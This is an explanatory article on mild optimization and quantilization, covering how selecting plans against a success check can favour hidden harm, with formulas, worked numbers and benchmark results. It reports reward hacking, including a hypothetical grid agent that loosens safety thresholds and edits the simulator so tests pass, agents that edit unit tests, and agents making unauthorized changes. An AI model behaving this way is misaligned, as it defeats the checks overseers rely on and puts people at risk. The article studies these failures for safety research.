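# Mild optimization and harmful plans that pass success checks

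## Success checks, hidden harm and the strength of selection

Mild optimization is a group of AI safety methods that deliberately limit how strongly an AI system selects among possible plans by their score. A system that searches for a plan that passes a test of success may find one that also does damage the test does not measure. A mild optimizer stops short of the highest-scoring plan to make this less likely, usually with some loss of performance.

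LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on a discussion site for rationality and AI, illustrates the aim with a system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. A system that optimizes as hard as it can keeps working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score and, in the extreme case, fills galaxies with pink cars.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, was using the term "mild optimization" by 2016. Its research agenda, Taylor et al. (2016), asked how to design systems that "don't optimize more than they have to". The original version of the pink-car entry is *Mild optimization* on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles. It lists thirteen alternative names, including "soft optimization" and "good-not-great optimization". A shorter 2020 definition on LessWrong presents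 mild optimization as a way to mitigate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

### Why success is easier to test than harmlessness

A *plan* is a complete course of action the system could carry out, whether a single action, a computer program or a whole policy. A *success check* is the test or score used to decide whether a plan has done the task. *Hidden harm* is harm from a plan that the success check does not measure. A plan's *hidden cost* is its hidden harm expressed as a non-negative number. A *catastrophic plan* has hidden harm so large that even one occurrence is unacceptable.

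Whoever sets a task knows what result they want, so a success check only has to cover a few things. A check for harmlessness would have to cover everything else the plan could affect, including effects that turn up months later or in places that nobody monitors. In a passage quoted by Taylor et al., the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The objective doesn't penalize changes to those variables, so any change that raises the score even slightly is worth making. If people care about one of them, the result may be very bad.

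MIRI's *New paper* reprints the abstract of a paper on quantilizers by Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, who uses stock trading as her example. The system's task is to win money on the stock market. Its operators can verify its winnings to the cent from the account balance, but the balance does not show whether its trades set off a market crash. A plan that earns a million and crashes the market therefore scores the same as one that earns a million without a crash. If the system has bet on falling prices, causing a crash raises its score.

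*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid for a utility provider. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces the number of outages by loosening these thresholds, and it modifies the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. It then scores well on both measures while the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

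In the trading case, the check correctly measures a real profit but does not measure the harm. The grid agent went further and altered the simulator used to check its work. A utility could prevent this by locking the simulator, and the tests might then catch the loosened thresholds. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can typically patch a score against any particular failure once somebody has identified it, but they object that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. Taylor et al. reach the same conclusion using the example of a system that has to build a house for a homeless family. Designers can add a penalty for tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials, but they cannot always anticipate which penalties they will need.

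Both examples are thought experiments, but Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results, which resembles the simulator edit on a small scale. They acknowledge that most documented cases of reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting a flaw in a score, have been benign. The examples therefore show that a harmful plan can pass, but not how often this happens. The frequency depends on where the system gets its plans and how it chooses among them.

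### The base distribution

Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent taking random actions on the grid software would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even producing a code change that the utility accepted would take considerable skill. In their account, the danger comes from competently pursuing a flawed score. This is a large part of the case for mild optimization, because if harmful plans are rare in some ordinary source of plans, a system that draws from that source and selects only gently should rarely choose one.

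*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the situation to a heap of apples. If the heap is large and contains one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible might end up selecting from only bad apples.

The *base distribution* is the probability distribution over plans that a mild optimizer starts from. Taylor suggested a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. A language model's samples, before any selection, can also serve as the base distribution. The *pass rate*, written *s*, is the share of the base distribution that passes the success check. A *maximizer* picks the plan with the highest score, however rare that plan is in the base distribution.

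Suppose 2% of the base distribution passes, so *s* = 0.02. Suppose also that 0.1% of all plans are harmful and half of the harmful plans pass. Out of 100,000 plans drawn from the base distribution, about 2,000 pass, 100 are harmful, and 50 are harmful and pass. These counts are of very little use for predicting whether a maximizer will choose one of the 50, because it chooses the plan that scores highest, however many harmful plans there are.

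### Pass/fail checks and graded scores

Some success checks return only a pass or a fail, while others return a graded score, such as the money earned or the number of outages. A pass/fail check gives the system no reason to prefer one of the 2,000 passing plans in the example over another. With a graded score, the system can keep selecting among them, first the best 100 and eventually the best one. Each cut favours whatever raises the score, including any harm that happens to raise it. A grid agent that has already met its outage target can still improve its score by loosening the thresholds a little more.

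A pass/fail check can turn into a graded one when a system is uncertain whether its plans will work and ranks them by their probability of passing. One example on LessWrong is a painting system that receives a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with 0.999, so even with this modest goal it can always gain by making success more certain. Taylor et al. describe a similar system that is instructed to make only 1,000 paperclips and uses every resource at its disposal to make certain that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults.

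### Measuring the strength of selection

When Taylor et al. wrote their agenda, they considered it unclear how to measure optimization, and therefore how to penalize too much of it. A base distribution makes this easier, because the strength of selection is then the distance between what the system chooses and what the base distribution would have produced. The probability of plan x is γ(x) under the base distribution and π(x) under the selecting system.

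The *probability ratio* π(x)/γ(x) is the number of times likelier a plan is under the selecting system than under the base distribution. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, taken over the plans as the selecting system chooses them:

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(x) ln [π(x)/γ(x)]

With the natural logarithm, as in this formula, the unit is the nat.

Measuring optimization in *bits* goes back to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divides by the total number of possible outcomes, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. For a system that keeps only the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, this is log₂(1/*q*), so each additional bit halves the fraction of plans kept.

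The table shows the measures for two systems. The first draws at random from the passing 2%, in proportion to the base probabilities. The second is a maximizer whose top-scoring plan has a base probability of one in a million.

| Measure | Random draw from the passing 2% | Maximizer, one plan in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | 50 for every passing plan, 0 for all others | 1,000,000 for the chosen plan |
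| KL divergence | 3.9 nats | 13.8 nats |
| Bits | 5.6 | 19.9 |

For this simple kind of selection, the rows give the same information, because the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio and the number of bits is the ratio's base-2 logarithm. If a graded score lets the system keep only the best 100 of the 2,000 passing plans, the ratio rises from 50 to 1,000 and the number of bits rises from 5.6 to about 10.

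Under other selection methods, the measures can differ widely. Suppose a system follows the base distribution 99% of the time and otherwise carries out one particular plan whose base probability is one in a million. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is only about 0.08 nats, but that plan has become about 10,000 times more likely. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay low even when a catastrophic plan becomes much more likely, so limiting it is a weaker safeguard than limiting every probability ratio.

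The figures also depend on the choice of base distribution. Yudkowsky notes that a solution that seems obvious to a human might be very hard for a chimpanzee to find. Similarly, a working program is extremely rare among random strings of characters but fairly common in the output of experienced programmers, so the same program can represent many bits of selection or hardly any. Readers of his post objected that the measure leaves out how many trials a search needed. That omission matters less for hidden harm, because the risk depends mainly on which plan the system carries out rather than on the work of finding it.

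Selection strength can vary continuously. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with four states of different value, a starting distribution over them, and a parameter for optimizing power. When the parameter is 0, the starting distribution is unchanged. At 1, probability shifts from the two lower-valued states to the two higher-valued ones. At 10, only the highest-valued state is more likely than it was in the starting distribution, and it is much more likely than the others. As the parameter grows without limit, the probability that the value exceeds any given level below the maximum approaches 1, and the system behaves as a maximizer.

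Failures may also change in kind as selection grows stronger. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from the goal behind it, and notes that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power. The adversarial form, in which another agent or a process produced by the system's own optimization manipulates the proxy, comes last. It is also the hardest to observe while optimization is weak, so a good safety record under weak selection is poor evidence about what will happen under strong selection.

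### Limits on selection

Taylor et al. wrote that many AI systems in 2016 were mild optimizers only because they lacked the resources and capabilities to optimize harder, and expected this limit to become less and less dependable as systems improved. Deliberate limits already existed in computer games, where developers often restrict how many moves ahead a computer opponent can search because playing against one at full strength would be no fun.

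Research on hidden harm has concentrated on a few such limits:

- Quantilization, Taylor's proposal, draws a plan at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, ranked by score, which keeps the expected hidden cost to at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.
- Satisficing accepts a plan whose score reaches a fixed threshold.
- Bounded search restricts how many plans the system draws from the base distribution, as in best-of-*N* sampling, which keeps the best of *N* draws, or how far it may move from that distribution, as with the KL penalty that Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe as a common countermeasure to undesired behaviour.

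For each of them, we can ask how much the limit reduces the risk of hidden harm compared with a maximizer, what risk remains, especially when the base distribution itself contains catastrophic plans, and how much the limit reduces task performance. The answers are connected. In the numerical example, a system that did not select at all would choose a harmful plan only once in a thousand attempts but fail at its task 98 times in a hundred. A useful system therefore has to select to some degree, and Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a limited amount of optimization gives better results than none.

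## How selecting on a success check changes the rate of hidden harm

When a system carries out only plans that pass a success check, the share of those plans that are harmful may be higher than, lower than, or the same as in the base distribution. For a pass/fail check, this share depends on the pass rate *s* and on *b*, the share of the base distribution made up of harmful plans that pass.

### Harm among passing plans

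Suppose a system draws plans from the base distribution until one passes, and then carries out that plan. The probability that it does harm is the share of passing plans that are harmful:

P(harmful | passes) = *b*/*s*

In the numerical example, *s* is 2% and *b* is 0.05%, so 2.5% of passing plans are harmful. That is 25 times the 0.1% rate in the base distribution.

Bayes' rule shows where the increase comes from. If *h* is the share of all plans in the base distribution that are harmful, then

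*b*/*s* = *h* × P(passes | harmful)/*s*

The last part of this formula divides the pass rate of harmful plans by the pass rate of all plans. Selection therefore raises the rate of harm only if harmful plans pass more often than average. In the example, harmful plans pass 50% of the time and all plans pass 2% of the time, which gives the factor of 25.

Harmful plans cannot pass more than 100% of the time, so the factor cannot exceed 1/*s*. In the example, 2% of plans pass, so the ceiling is 50. Since 0.1% of all plans are harmful, at most 5% of passing plans are harmful. An operator can calculate both limits without knowing why harmful plans pass.

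The ceiling limits only how many times the rate of harm can multiply, so the final rate still depends on the base rate. If 2% of the base distribution were harmful instead of 0.1%, a 50-fold rise would make every passing plan harmful.

### How the rate varies with the task

The table changes the example in several ways. The share of harmful plans in the base distribution is 0.1% throughout.

| Case | Pass rate *s* | Share of harmful plans that pass | Harm among passing plans | Change |
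|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm makes passing less likely | 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 10 times lower |
| Harm unrelated to passing | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | None |
| Numerical example | 2% | 50% | 2.5% | 25 times higher |
| Every harmful plan passes | 2% | 100% | 5% | 50 times higher |
| Very hard task | One in a million | 0.05% | 50% | 500 times higher |

Harm can make a plan less likely to pass when it damages something the check relies on. A plan that deletes a customer database will probably fail a test that reads from that database. Harm is unrelated to passing when the check covers a different part of the work. A program that writes passwords to a log file may pass its functional tests as often as one that does not.

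Selecting on a success check raises the rate of hidden harm when the harm helps a plan pass the check. When the grid agent loosens safety thresholds, that harmful change reduces outages, so plans of this kind pass more often than plans that try to make the grid more reliable.

On the very hard task, only one plan in a million passes. The 1/*s* ceiling is then a million, which gives no protection because a thousand-fold rise from 0.1% already reaches 100%. Harmful plans outnumber passing plans by 1,000 to 1, so if just one harmful plan in 2,000 passes, as in the table, half of all passing plans are harmful. Because harmless plans fail even more often than harmful ones, a developer who saw nearly all the harmful plans they tested fail might be wrongly reassured.

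Tasks may also become harder for harmless plans only. In the numerical example, 1.95% of the base distribution passes harmlessly and 0.05% passes and does harm. If harmless passes fall to 0.05% of the distribution while the shortcut works as well as before, half of the passing plans are harmful. If they fall to one plan in a million, 99.8% of the passing plans are harmful. Rewriting a test file is no harder when the programming problem is hard, so a pass on a very hard task deserves more suspicion than a pass on an easy one.

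### Why drawing more plans does not help

Any method that only samples from the base distribution and keeps what passes has a hidden-harm rate of at least *b*/*s*. A pass/fail check gives the same result for all 2,000 passing plans in the example, so the system has no information to separate the 50 harmful ones from the other 1,950.

Drawing more plans raises the chance of finding one that passes, from 2% with one draw to about 64% with up to 50 and about 98% with up to 200. It doesn't change the chance that an accepted plan is harmful, which stays at 2.5%. The risk of harm per task still rises, from 0.05% with one draw to 1.6% with up to 50 and almost 2.5% with up to 200, because the system more often finds a plan to carry out.

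Developers can get the rate of hidden harm below the floor with a better base distribution or a check that catches more harmful plans. A quantilizer can also get below it by using a fraction *q* larger than the pass rate, but it will then carry out some plans that fail the check.

These figures assume that the system can check a plan without carrying it out. That is realistic for code in an isolated test environment, but less so for a trading plan whose success check is the account balance. If the system has to carry out every plan it draws, it needs 50 draws on average to get one pass, and each draw has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. The expected number of harmful plans carried out per completed task is then 0.05, twice the 0.025 in the original example, because harmful plans that fail the check now also do harm.

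### Graded scores and the highest-scoring plan

The 1/*s* ceiling applies when a system treats all passing plans alike. A maximizer with a graded score picks the highest-scoring plan, so the probability of harm is 100% if that plan is harmful.

Suppose the 2,000 passing plans in the example have different scores that are unrelated to harm. The top plan then has a 2.5% chance of being harmful, the same as for a plan drawn at random from those that pass. However, a maximizer chooses the same plan whenever it gets the same task, so it does harm either every time or never. If harm raises the score, as it can in the stock-trading example, the top plan is much more likely to be one of the 50 harmful ones.

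A score can be a good guide to quality on average and still rank the worst plan first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs of a language model. Acceptability is the probability that the people deploying the model would find an output acceptable. The score gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature that raters happened to reward.

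| Output | Base probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88 in the base distribution. Anyone who checked the score on ordinary samples would conclude that it works well, because almost all of them are outputs 1 and 2, which it ranks correctly. But output 3 is the least acceptable of the three and has the highest score.

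Gans uses the example to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that makes outputs with high predicted ratings more likely. The method multiplies each base probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger selection. Gans gives the average acceptability with no selection and in the limit of very strong selection, and the same formula gives the values in between:

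| λ | Probability of output 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

Weak selection helps because it mostly moves probability from output 2 to output 1. Once output 2 has almost no probability left, further selection can only move probability from output 1 to output 3, and the average falls well below its starting value.

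By contrast, a pass/fail check based on the same score protects against this kind of failure only while a reasonable share of good plans can still pass it. With a pass mark of 0.6, outputs 1 and 3 pass and the pass rate *s* is 51%. Output 3 makes up 3.9% of passing outputs, and average acceptability is 0.88, slightly better than the best row in the table. But if the pass mark is 0.63, only output 3 passes. The pass rate is then 2%, the ceiling is 50, and the probability of the worst output rises by that full factor, from 2% to 100%.

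*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), offers a general hypothesis about why outputs like the third one exist. A score compresses many things people care about into one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. For example, a flawed grader might give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Stronger optimization then moves probability towards the behaviours that earn high scores most easily. The hypothesis does not predict how common such outputs are in any particular base distribution, so that has to be measured.

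### Measured rates in code and office work

Benchmarks that test code separately for function and security give a direct estimate of *b*/*s*. A security flaw is only a potential harm until somebody exploits it, but it counts as hidden harm because the functional tests do not detect it.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions describe what the code should do but never mention security. Hidden functional tests check whether the code works, and hidden security tests run a known attack against it. Claude Fable 5 did best of the six coding agents on the combined measure of function and security. Its code passed the functional tests on 410 tasks and was vulnerable on 297 of those, or 72%. Kimi K3's code passed them on 411 tasks and was vulnerable on 337, or 82%. Across all six agents, 1,773 of the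 2,347 working solutions were vulnerable, or 76%.

One task was to rebuild a service that attaches storage devices by running a system command. All six agents produced code that passed the same functional tests. Four supplied the command's arguments as a separate list, which is safe. The other two inserted the arguments into a shell command string, so anyone who could edit a stored file path could run their own commands. In another task, Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own for a program that imports configuration files, and found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. The code then failed all four hidden security tests because none of the 33 checks had used a file designed as an attack.

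Wu and colleagues chose tasks where a serious vulnerability was known to be possible, so these rates are not an estimate for everyday programming. The rates varied greatly with the type of flaw. Working code was vulnerable in 56% of attempts on memory-safety tasks, where the defence is usually a check that careful programmers write anyway, and in 99% of attempts on tasks where the code had to withhold sensitive information.

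Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DualGauge*, ran a similar comparison on 307 tasks in three programming languages, with a language model judging whether each attack had succeeded. On the Python tasks, the coding agent Codex passed all functional tests 46.7% of the time and all functional and security tests 24.3% of the time. About 48% of the programs that passed the functional tests therefore failed at least one security test.

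Outside programming, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. An automatic check compares every change an agent makes with a list of changes the user authorized. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorized change. Many of these runs were on ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and any guess counted as a violation. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%.

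The table compares harm among passing runs with harm among all runs. "Harm" means a failed security test in the code benchmarks and an unauthorized change in the office tasks.

| Source and system | Pass rate | Harm, all runs | Harm, passing runs | Ceiling 1/*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 75% | 72% | 1.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, Kimi K3 | 91% | 82% | 82% | 1.1 |
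| Patir and colleagues, Codex, Python | 47% | 49% | 48% | 2.1 |
| Patir and colleagues, GPT-5, Python | 39% | 66% | 62% | 2.6 |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 11 models | 89% | 15% | 13% | 1.1 |

Selecting on the success check does not noticeably raise the rate of harm in any of these rows, and in most it lowers the rate slightly. The small reductions in the code benchmarks may not be real improvements, because a program that does not compile can fail both sets of tests and so add to the harm recorded among failed runs. More importantly, harm was already common in what the agents produced, and the functional tests removed almost none of it.

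The benchmarks are a poor guide to the numerical example, where harm is rare and few plans pass. With a pass rate of 91%, selection can multiply the rate of harm by at most about 1.1, however closely harm and success are connected. Testing for the 25-fold rise would require tasks that agents almost always fail.

Wu and colleagues also changed the base distribution while keeping the check the same. They added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was secure as well as functional, and reran four of the agents. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the pass rate hardly changed, but the vulnerable share of working code fell from 72% to 47%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that share fell only from about 76% to 73%. A simple instruction can therefore reduce *b* considerably in some models, though much of the harm remained in all four.

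Among agents given company policies to follow, the share of successful runs that break a policy depends heavily on the design of the check. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) includes a simulated airline service desk, where the check compares the final state of the database with the expected state. A forbidden change to the database often makes the task fail too, so few successful runs broke a policy (1 of 152 in one set and 10 of 189 in another). On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools such as banking software, a run could more easily succeed despite a violation, and 71 of 570 successful runs contained one.

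A database comparison still misses harm that leaves no record. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 airline runs in which GPT-5 received full marks but a language model judge flagged a violation of procedure. A closer review confirmed violations in 30 of the runs. In some, GPT-5 offered compensation that the policy did not allow, and in others it gave the customer wrong information about cancellation rules.

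All of these rates depend on the hidden tests, which have gaps. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) notes that BaxBench, a security benchmark for web applications, runs only one to four security tests per scenario. On two DualGauge tasks, the code did not run, but the judge read it and marked every security test as passed. Errors like these hide harm, while others overstate it. Two BaxBench scenarios can never report a secure application, because their security tests end without a result.

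### Evidence on repeated sampling

None of the three benchmarks in the table varies the number of samples. Wu and colleagues and *Task Success Is Not Enough* ran each task once per model. Patir and colleagues define a measure for *k* samples, the probability that at least one of *k* programs is both functional and secure, but they drew only one program per task. Even with more samples, that measure would not show how often a user ends up with harmful code. It rises as *k* grows, but a user who can run only the functional tests cannot tell which program is secure.

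Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) provide the closest evidence in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, though they studied incorrect code rather than insecure code. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and used its unit tests as the success check. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to find which passing solutions were wrong. As the *b*/*s* relation implies, resampling could not reduce the share of wrong solutions among those that passed. This share was larger for weaker models, and some could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts.

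Stroebl and colleagues also found that problems needing more attempts tended to be harder and to produce more false passes. The rate of hidden faults across a set of tasks can therefore rise with the number of attempts, even though *b*/*s* is constant for each task. Suppose an easy task has a pass rate of 50% and 1% of its passing plans are harmful, while a hard task has a pass rate of 1% and 20% of its passing plans are harmful. With one attempt at each, nearly all accepted plans come from the easy task, and 1.4% of accepted plans are harmful. With unlimited attempts, both tasks always produce an accepted plan, so the rate rises to 10.5%.

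Stroebl and colleagues estimated when further attempts stop being worthwhile by giving each correct solution a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty of up to 8. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for computing time. For some weak models, it was zero when the penalty for a false pass exceeded the value of a correct solution.

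## Quantilization and its guarantee

The 1/*s* limit on how much selection can raise the rate of harm applies only to pass/fail checks. Quantilization also provides a limit for graded scores, using a fraction *q* that the designer fixes in advance.

Taylor proved the 1/*q* limit on quantilization's expected hidden cost and showed that no rule with the same worst-case cost achieves a higher expected score. Both proofs rest on assumptions about hidden harm that hold for only some tasks.

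### How a quantilizer chooses a plan

A quantilizer ranks the plans in the base distribution by their score, *U*(*x*), and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to *q*. It then draws one of these at random in proportion to their base probabilities, so a plan that was twice as likely as another kept plan is still twice as likely. With *q* = 10%, every plan in the top tenth becomes 10 times as likely and the rest become impossible.

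At *q* = 100%, the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution, so it imitates humans if that distribution consists of human demonstrations. As *q* shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer that can choose only among plans in the base distribution.

Many plans may have exactly the score at which the cut falls, so the definition needs a rule for ties. Let *M* be the lowest score for which the plans scoring above *M* have a total base probability of at most *q*. Call that total *A*, and let *T* be the total base probability of the plans that score exactly *M*. The quantilizer's probability for plan *x* is then:

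- γ(*x*)/*q* if *U*(*x*) is above *M*
- γ(*x*)/*q* × (*q* − *A*)/*T* if *U*(*x*) equals *M*
- 0 if *U*(*x*) is below *M*.

Plans above *M* together receive *A*/*q* of the probability, and the tied plans share the rest in proportion to their base probabilities. The factor (*q* − *A*)/*T* is at most 1, so a tied plan's base probability never increases by a larger factor than that of a plan above the cut.

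*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses this proportional rule, while *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lets the designer put tied plans in any order. The difference matters for a pass/fail check because all passing plans are tied. In the numerical example, 2,000 of 100,000 plans pass, and 50 of those are harmful. With *q* = 1%, the top fraction is equivalent to 1,000 plans. Under the proportional rule, the quantilizer chooses a harmful plan 2.5% of the time. If the designer's order placed the harmful plans first, all 50 would be among the 1,000 and the rate would be 5%.

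Under the proportional rule, a quantilizer with a pass/fail check and *q* no larger than the pass rate *s* is equivalent to sampling from the passing plans. No plan scores above a pass, so *A* is 0 and *T* is *s*, and the formula for a passing plan reduces to γ(*x*)/*s*. This formula doesn't contain *q*, so lowering *q* from 2% to 1% or 0.01% leaves the rate of harm at 2.5%. *q* affects the outcome only if the score is graded or *q* is larger than *s*.

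### The limit on hidden cost

The definition guarantees that no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times likelier than it was in the base distribution. If *c*(*x*) is the hidden cost of plan *x*, the bound on the expected hidden cost follows in one line:

Σ π(*x*) *c*(*x*) ≤ Σ [γ(*x*)/*q*] *c*(*x*) = (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*x*) *c*(*x*)

The sum on the right is the average hidden cost of the base distribution. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times that cost on average, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

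The score does not appear in this inequality, so the bound holds even if the most harmful plans all have the highest scores. But it requires every hidden cost to be zero or more. If some plans had hidden benefits, the quantilizer might drop those plans and keep the harmful ones they had been offsetting.

We can set the hidden cost to 1 for catastrophic plans and 0 for all others, so that the expected cost is the probability of choosing a catastrophic plan. MIRI gives the example of a system whose goal is to reduce cancer rates and which could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A maximizer would certainly carry out such a plan if it had the highest score. If catastrophic plans make up one in a million of the base distribution and *q* is 1%, the quantilizer would choose one with a probability of at most 100 in a million, or one in ten thousand.

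The probability of catastrophe reaches one in ten thousand only if every catastrophic plan ranks in the top 1%. If catastrophe is unrelated to the score, the probability remains one in a million. Both figures are for a single choice, and a system that quantilizes repeatedly needs a separate analysis.

A developer can rarely list every plan with its base probability, but the system can instead draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution, rank them, and carry out one of the best 10 at random. The ceiling still holds exactly, because each draw has probability γ(*x*) of producing plan *x*, and the system carries out any particular draw with probability at most 1/10. The total probability of *x* is therefore at most 1,000 × γ(*x*)/10, which is 100 times its base probability.

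The table applies different values of *q* to the numerical example. The "worst ranking" column assumes a graded score that places every passing plan above every failing one and, within each group, places the harmful plans above the harmless ones.

| *q* | Chance of success | Harm, pass/fail check | Harm, worst ranking | Bound from 1/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.54% | 1% | 1% |
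| 4% | 50% | 1.28% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.5% | 50% | 100% |

At 2% and below, the bound is twice the worst-ranking figure because it includes all 100 harmful plans, even though 50 of them fail the check. A designer who knew that only half of the harmful plans pass could halve the bound in these rows.

With the pass/fail check, raising *q* from 2% to 4% roughly halves the rate of harm but also halves the rate of success, so the share of successful runs that are harmful stays at 2.5%. With a graded score, a larger *q* can reduce both the rate of harm and this share. In the worst ranking, raising *q* from 0.1% to 2% cuts the rate of harm from 50% to 2.5%, and the system still succeeds every time.

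### Why no other rule does better

The optimality result applies to a designer who knows that hidden cost is never negative and that its average over the base distribution is at most some number *k*. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) makes the same assumptions with *k* set to 1.

If *r* is the largest probability ratio of any rule for choosing plans, the rule's expected hidden cost is at most *r* × *k*, by the same argument as before. It reaches this bound if all the hidden cost belongs to a single plan *x* whose ratio is *r*, and that plan has a cost of *k*/γ(*x*). The average cost over the base distribution is then exactly *k*, as the designer assumed, and the rule's expected cost is *r* × *k*. A designer with no further knowledge cannot rule out this case, so the rule's worst-case expected cost is *r* × *k*.

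A designer who wants to keep the worst-case harm at or below *k*/*q* must therefore use a rule that never multiplies any plan's probability by more than 1/*q*. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within that limit by giving the top-ranked plan as much probability as the limit allows, then the next plan, and so on until the probability runs out. Any other rule within the limit gives some probability to a lower-scoring plan while a higher-scoring one still has room for more, so moving that probability to the higher-scoring plan would raise the expected score.

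The result shows why a quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring plans, although these may look the most suspicious. Discarding them would lower the expected score, because their probability would move to lower-scoring plans. It would not lower the worst-case harm, because the harm could just as well come from a plan that remains. A designer with evidence that harm was concentrated in the highest-scoring plans could do better by discarding those plans, but the proof does not assume the designer has such evidence.

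Gans's example of three language-model outputs can be used to compare quantilization with the exponential formula used in training from human feedback. At λ = 0.04, the exponential formula multiplies the probability of the least acceptable output by about 3.1 and gives an average score of 0.617. A quantilizer that allows the same maximum increase in any output's probability has a *q* of about 33%. It gives the least acceptable output the same probability as the formula does, but its average score is 0.621 and its average acceptability is 0.87, compared with 0.86 for the formula. The exponential formula does worse because it leaves some probability on output 2, which has the lowest score.

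The difference is much larger for methods that combine the score with a measure of similarity to the demonstrations and choose the plan with the best total. Such a method gives one plan a probability of 100%, so its largest ratio is 1 divided by that plan's base probability. When plans vary continuously, any single plan has a base probability of zero, as Carey points out, so the worst-case harm has no limit.

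### The score as an estimate of true value

Taylor later gave a second interpretation of the quantilizer, which treats the score as an estimate of a plan's true value instead of starting from hidden cost. Let *V*(*x*) be the true value of plan *x*, including everything the designer cares about. Suppose the designer knows that the estimate's average error over the base distribution is at most *k*.

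A bound of *k* on the average error only very loosely limits the error for any one rare plan. If a plan's base probability is one in a million, the score could overstate its value by a million times *k* without the average error exceeding *k*, and a maximizer might choose that plan.

Because the designer wants a guarantee, only overestimates matter. In the worst case, the true value never exceeds the score, and the gap acts like a hidden loss that averages at most *k*. This is the same problem as before, so a quantilizer with a suitable *q* gives the best guarantee. Its expected true value is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. If this bound is negative for every *q*, and doing nothing has a value of zero, the system should do nothing.

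Suppose in the numerical example a pass is worth 1, a harmless failure is worth 0, and a harmful plan has a true value of −10 whether or not it passes. The score is wrong by 11 on the 0.05% of plans that pass and do harm, and by 10 on the 0.05% that fail and do harm, so the average error is 0.0105. With *q* = 2%, the guaranteed value is 1 − 0.0105/0.02, or 0.475. The actual value is higher, at 0.725, because the quantilizer never chooses the harmful plans that fail. If harmful plans are worth −20 instead, the guarantee falls just below zero. A designer who knew only the average error would then choose to do nothing, although quantilizing would be worth 0.475 on average.

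To use this reading, a designer needs some reason to believe the average error is small. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests a generalization bound, a statistical limit on how inaccurate a learned model will be on new examples. The system would use the bound to set its own *q*, selecting less strongly when its score was less reliable.

Generalization bounds normally assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. That suits a quantilizer, whose guarantee also depends on average error over a fixed distribution. However, these bounds limit the difference between the learned score and the ratings used to train it. If the raters did not notice a harm, the score can match their ratings perfectly and still fail to reflect it. Most hidden harm comes from such errors in the ratings, which the bounds do not cover.

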